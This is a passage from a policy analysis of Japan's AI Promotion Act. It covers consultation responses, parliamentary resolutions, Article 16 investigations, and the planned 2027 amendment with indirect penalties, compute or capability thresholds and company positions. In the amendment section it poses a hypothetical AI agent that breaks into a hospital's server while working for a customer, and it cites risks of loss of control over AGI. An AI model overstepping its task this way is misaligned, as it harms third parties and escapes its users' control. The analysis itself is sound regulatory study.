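Creators' groups were among the sharpest critics. NAFCA said that other countries were regulating to protect their citizens' rights while Japan was offering its own citizens' rights to the world. It found this hard to reconcile with the government's support for the content industry. It wanted the report to count the people who supply training data among the main parties in AI, and to recognise the use of someone's voice in pornography without consent as a distinct risk. The Recording Industry Association of Japan asked for compulsory labels on AI-generated content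 and a way for rights holders to learn quickly which works a developer had used. The newspaper publishers' association also wanted developers to disclose their training data, and cited European rules that let publishers opt their content out of training.

The national association of consumer advisers argued that equal rules for Japanese and foreign companies would let people use AI services with confidence. It also asked the government to analyse the particular risks consumers face and base its measures on the results.

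Businesses mostly supported the light-touch approach, but differed on how much regulation they would accept. The Japan Association of New Economy feared that penalties would discourage research and preferred general duties without them, which is close to what Article 7 provides. It opposed copying the EU's high-risk category for credit scoring because Japanese lending laws already cover the field. Yayoi, an accounting software company, accepted that the government might need compulsory powers of investigation, but only in cases that gravely affect people's lives, safety or property. Workday, a large vendor of human resources software, wanted something closer to the EU model than Japan adopted. It supported regulation based on impact assessments and wanted the government to designate high-risk uses, including employment decisions.

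The Interim Report relied most on the assumption that Japanese companies are law-abiding. JEITA, the electronics industry association, argued that this should not be the starting point, because foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan. It did not ask for penalties, and it added that many foreign companies have higher ethical standards than Japanese ones. Even so, its point weakens the argument for leaving penalties out, because the companies with the most powerful models may not share the habits that are supposed to make voluntary rules work.

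JEITA also wanted any new law to focus on the two risks for which the draft report's table listed no existing statute: harmful interaction between people and AI, and loss of control over artificial general intelligence. Officials added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention to the table for the first risk, at an individual's suggestion.

Some commentators also objected to the process. Members of the public wanted the government to include rights holders in the deliberations or at least hear from them, and the AI Governance Association asked it to consider letting outsiders observe the meetings. Habuka agreed with much of the outcome but criticised the study group's discussions as closed and called for a more open process.

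### The resolutions attached to the bill

Parliament recorded its reservations in two non-binding resolutions on how the government should apply the Act. The House of Representatives' Cabinet Committee adopted a 15-point resolution on 24 April 2025, and the House of Councillors' Cabinet Committee adopted a 20-point one on 27 May, the day before the bill passed.

Both resolutions open with a request that the government promote research on AI alignment, described as making AI act in accordance with human ethics, values and purposes. The Act does not mention alignment. The resolutions set no budget or deadline for the research, so the request has little effect unless the government includes it in the AI Basic Plan.

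The committees were more specific about enforcement. The lower house asked officials not to demand excessive information from companies, but also told the government to study effective measures against companies that reject guidance on matters that could pose serious risks. The upper house extended this to overseas companies and asked for a system to detect accidents, or signs of them, early. Both committees wanted the government to consider binding rules, stricter for greater risks, if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. The EU's tiers also match stricter rules to greater risks, but the committees would apply this principle only after a gap in the law had appeared.

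The upper house also added points on AI's effects on employment and on data centres' electricity use. It asked the government to give particular consideration to rights holders when it considers changes to intellectual property law. Most parties could therefore vote for a law without penalties while recording that they might want penalties later.

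## Whether voluntary cooperation has worked

By November 2026 the Japanese government had found that some companies do not cooperate without the threat of a penalty. On 18 November a working group reviewing the AI Promotion Act circulated a draft outline of changes. In it, officials wrote that "some businesses" had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16, which covers studying AI and giving guidance. They did not name the businesses or the investigations, according to 日本時事新聞.

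This is weak evidence of how companies in general behave, because it is a single sentence, with no count of requests or refusals, from officials who were asking for more power. But even a few refusals would matter if they came from developers of powerful models. The Act's light-touch approach could still work if a small business, such as a bakery with a chatbot, didn't respond, but it depended much more on those developers' cooperation.

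### The Article 16 investigations

The first two investigations covered apps that generate sexual deepfakes, including child pornography, and the use of AI in hiring and staff appraisal. The Cabinet Office summarised the main findings in September 2025. AI had made sexual deepfakes easy to produce, and non-profit groups were recording more cases. Vendors in Japan were already selling AI systems that support job interviews, pay reviews and staff placement. Only some companies used them, but officials expected the number to grow. Officials said they would consider countermeasures against deepfakes and, "if necessary", for AI in hiring.

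Market-wide findings like these help a ministry decide whether a problem deserves attention, but they do not show whether a particular tool marked down a rejected applicant. To find that out, officials need data that only the vendor or the employer holds, and a company with a biased tool has the least reason to share it.

In January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X, Elon Musk's platform, to make immediate improvements because people were using its AI service, Grok, to make fake sexual images of real people. X had not responded by 16 January, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026), and Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, said the government would examine every option, including legal measures. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that officials might issue guidance under the AI law if they saw no improvement. Guidance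 was the next step under the Act, but X could have ignored it as it had ignored the request.

Ten days later, the European Commission opened a formal inquiry into X over the same images (Rankin, 2026, *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images made by Grok*). It acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not the EU AI Act. The episode therefore supports the case for enforceable powers, but not for the AI Act's risk tiers. It also does not prove that X was one of the uncooperative businesses in the November draft.

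Kiuchi had described a fairly broad role for Article 16. On 27 May 2025, the day before the bill passed, Toshiko Takeya of Komeito asked him in the upper house whether the bill contained measures against AI-generated child pornography. According to 国会まるごとナビ, a site that indexes parliamentary debates, he answered that where cases were difficult to handle under existing law and people's rights were at risk, the government would investigate under Article 16 and then give guidance, advice or information.

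In October 2026, a member of the working group read the article more narrowly, as applying only after an infringement has happened, and asked whether officials should be able to demand reports when one is only likely. The minutes also record the view that voluntary information-gathering "works in some places and not in others", and that it may be time to require some disclosures by law. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports both comments without names because the minutes give none. If the narrower reading is right, Kiuchi promised parliament earlier intervention than the Act clearly provides for.

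### What the amendment would do

The working group has seven members and first met on 28 October 2026. Two of them, Ikegai and Tonomura, had worked on the governing party's 2024 draft on legal governance. The government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a bill on 27 November. Ministers hope to submit the bill to parliament in the 2027 ordinary session.

To set the bill's scope, officials separated AI above a certain level of performance from other AI, and a few specific risks from other risks. They saw a strong need for binding law only where high-performance AI poses one of those specific risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else.

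The risks in question are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. A provider is covered if its AI could play a central part in such harm and people in Japan use the service to a certain extent. Foreign providers that meet both tests are covered, but ordinary users are not. The working group was also wary of putting the same duties on companies that only build someone else's model into their own products, since the model's supplier is better placed to make it safe.

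Covered providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, according to a Kyodo report that the Chinese portal Sina relayed on 29 November. They would also have to prevent the AI from overstepping its task, for example by breaking into another company's servers. Providers would have to report serious harm, and the government could demand further information.

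Suppose a foreign company sells an AI agent in Japan, and the agent breaks into a hospital's server while working for a customer. Under the present Act, officials may ask the company what went wrong, but it faces no consequences if it declines to answer. Under the outline, the company would have to report the incident and answer follow-up questions. If officials thought its safeguards were inadequate, they would first recommend improvements, then issue an order if the company ignored the recommendations. The company would be penalized over its safeguards only if it disobeyed the order, but it could also be penalized for failing to report the incident.

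The company would not be penalised for the break-in itself or for having weak safeguards at the time, so the working group calls the penalties "indirect". Someone at the group's first meeting had raised direct penalties and emergency orders for cases affecting public safety, but the November draft rejected direct penalties for acts or omissions in developing or using AI. One passage in that draft would penalise a company for ignoring a recommendation, but the draft's list of provisions mentions only orders and reporting duties. Kyodo's later account includes an order between the recommendation and the penalty.

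The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also describes on-site inspections and a power to name companies that defy recommendations or orders, which would settle the argument over whether the government can identify offenders. But the draft of 18 November left the type and level of the penalties open, and Jiji's report of the final outline, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, gives no maximum. The figures are therefore provisional until the government publishes a bill.

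### Where to draw the line

The working group compared the planned rules with the EU's and with US state laws such as California's. Both use training computation to identify the models that need special rules.

| | Training computation | Maximum financial penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations or more | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California and similar state laws | 10^26 operations or more | $1 million |
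| Japan's 2026 outline | No figure set | 100 million yen, according to Faisal |

The American threshold is ten times the European one. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but is well below the threshold in California.

A working group member doubted that computation would remain a good guide, because developers will need less of it over time, and wanted the law to measure what models can do as well. The November draft refers to capability. A capability test would catch small but dangerous models that a computation threshold misses, but it is harder for companies to apply. A developer can add up its own training computation but may not know how officials will judge a model's ability to assist an attack. Another comment at the meeting was that companies will hold back if they cannot tell whether the law covers them. The Interim Report had made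 much the same argument against penalties in general.

The outline would give a larger role to Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates models. According to Faisal, the institute would assess how well models perform and whether their safeguards are adequate. Published tests and a clear cut-off would considerably reduce the uncertainty, but the draft contains neither.

### What the companies wanted

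On 11 November the working group heard from six companies: the Japanese firms NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, Google, and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI's papers.

Anthropic told the group that developers' voluntary efforts were "insufficient". It supported binding rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models. The legal requirements, it said, should include reporting serious incidents and producing risk reports every six months. It also wanted a single model evaluation and a single report to satisfy several countries, and proposed that reports under the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process count towards any legal duty.

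Google was more reluctant and advised against a "rigid approach". It asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before releasing a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them limited to cases that had caused serious damage in the country, and aligned with existing rules on reporting cyber incidents. It thought safety standards should apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it publishes its models' weights.

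SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, asked officials to collect only the information they needed and to protect trade secrets. It warned that if the rules did not reach services run from abroad, the burden would fall on the Japanese companies that complied. SoftBank had made a similar complaint in the consultation on the original law.

The outline adopted several of these points, including consistency with foreign rules, care with trade secrets and coverage of foreign services. It did not adopt everything Google asked for, because officials want information when serious harm is threatened as well as after it occurs.

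Anthropic's position is awkward for defenders of purely voluntary rules because it weakens the claim that penalties would necessarily alienate the companies Japan wants to attract. Jiji names Anthropic, along with OpenAI, as one of the companies the outline apparently has in mind. Anthropic's support does not show that the rules are well designed, however, because a developer that already spends heavily on safety has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same.

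### Whether Japan has abandoned Kiuchi's approach

In the working group's draft, officials wrote that the basic policy of promoting the development and use of AI "need not change", and called it inappropriate to regulate these activities as such. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, had told the first meeting that it was no longer enough to argue only about whether to tighten or loosen regulation.

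The contents of the outline are better evidence than official statements, because governments rarely announce that they are abandoning a policy. They fit the rule that Kiuchi's ministry had worked from, which Jiji reported in December 2024, that the law should regulate only what companies cannot be expected to deal with voluntarily. The government first asked for information, and now proposes to compel answers in a narrow field where some companies refused and the possible harm is severe. The biased hiring tool would remain under the guidelines and older employment law.

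The outline also keeps some of the advantage that an adviser had seen in a law without penalties, which is that companies can talk openly about problems. A provider would face a penalty for concealing a failure or defying an order, but not for a failure that it reports and then fixes. This partly addresses Habuka's concern that the Act could punish honest companies while those that kept quiet escaped.

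Guidance and a duty to cooperate are no longer judged to be enough for the most powerful AI. The Interim Report had declined to single out large models, even though its table listed no existing law for the loss of control over artificial general intelligence. The working group attributes the change to growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI-assisted attacks and unexpected behaviour. Critics can fairly answer that this gap in the law was already visible in 2025.

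The amendment applies Kiuchi's rule but also exposes a weakness in it. The rule gave the government no test for deciding when voluntary effort had failed, and in practice the government waited until companies had turned investigators away. Waiting is reasonable for a common, limited harm, because officials can learn from early cases, but it is a poor approach to a biological attack, where the first case may be the disaster.

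### AI use and investment since the bill

Kiuchi also argued that a light law would help Japan catch up. In the communications ministry's next survey after the one behind the bill, conducted between November 2024 and March 2025, 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI, according to the science journalist 小岩井 (2026).

| | Survey behind the bill | November 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
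| Japan | 9% | 26.7% |
| Germany | 35% | 59.2% |
| US | 46% | 68.8% |
| China | 56% | 81.2% |

Japan's share almost tripled, so it was catching up in relative terms, but it fell further behind in percentage points, gaining about 18 while each of the other countries gained more than 20. Neither result can be credited to or blamed on Japan's Act, which parliament passed two months after the survey ended. Germany gained about 24 points even though the EU AI Act had entered into force three months before the survey began. This is weak evidence in defence of European regulation, however, because most of the EU Act's duties did not yet apply.

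The government's investment figures are no easier to interpret. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 forecast that AI-related investment, such as spending on data centres, will triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. This is a projection, and it starts before the Act. It also appears to measure something different from the $0.7 billion of private investment that officials quoted in support of the bill. At the exchange rate in Faisal's article, 0.4 trillion yen is about $2.5 billion, more than three times the officials' figure for the year before.

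Higher numbers in later surveys will not by themselves isolate the law's effect, because AI systems have improved everywhere and Japan has introduced subsidies and a national plan alongside the Act. A fair test would need to compare similar companies under different rules or show that a company chose Japan because of the Act, and the national averages do neither.

There is better evidence about what hinders the use of AI, and much of it concerns older laws, whose obstacles an AI statute with no penalties does nothing to remove. In February and March 2026 the government asked the public to identify rules that hinder AI use, and received 610 submissions. A Cabinet Office paper from June links them to reforms on legal services, self-driving vehicles, property sales and doctors' use of AI to read medical images. One item concerns when a business that uses AI to recruit on an employer's behalf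 needs a permit under the Employment Security Act.

One Asia Lawyers note that the second AI Basic Plan, of July 2026, commits the government to keep actively reviewing the rules on AI. The Cabinet Office's slides from the same month give priority to AI for particular industries and to "physical AI", such as robots and vehicles. These fields already have plenty of regulation. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that by 5 December the government was planning to review more than 16,000 laws and rules to accommodate AI.

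The government justified a light AI law partly by pointing to the protection that existing laws already gave. If it now loosens those laws to promote AI, it will have to check that it is not removing the protection it relied on. A permit rule for recruiters, for example, may be needless paperwork for a software company, but it may also be one of the few reasons an official looks at how that company selects people.

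### Delays in Europe

The EU's difficulties give Kiuchi's side some support. The Commission proposed delaying the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. At the end of May 2026, Takashi Nakazaki of the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune still described Europe as preparing for full application, with a postponement possible. Supporters of binding rules had promised companies certainty, but companies had to decide whether to pay for compliance work without knowing when they would need it.

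A delay does not prove that the duties are unworkable. A vendor can examine its training data for bias whether the deadline falls in 2026 or 2027. Evidence from before the high-risk rules apply also cannot show how well they prevent harm.

The EU AI Act covers foreign providers that sell AI systems in the EU, including Japanese companies. A Japanese maker of hiring software with European customers must prepare for the high-risk rules regardless of what happens to Japan's amendment, while a competitor that sells only in Japan does not have to. The working group considered such overlaps when it called for Japan's new duties to be consistent with foreign ones, to spare global companies from doing the same work twice.

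In their comparison, Japan's officials cited the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk as the precedent. But they did not propose a version of its high-risk tier, which the Commission itself wanted to postpone.
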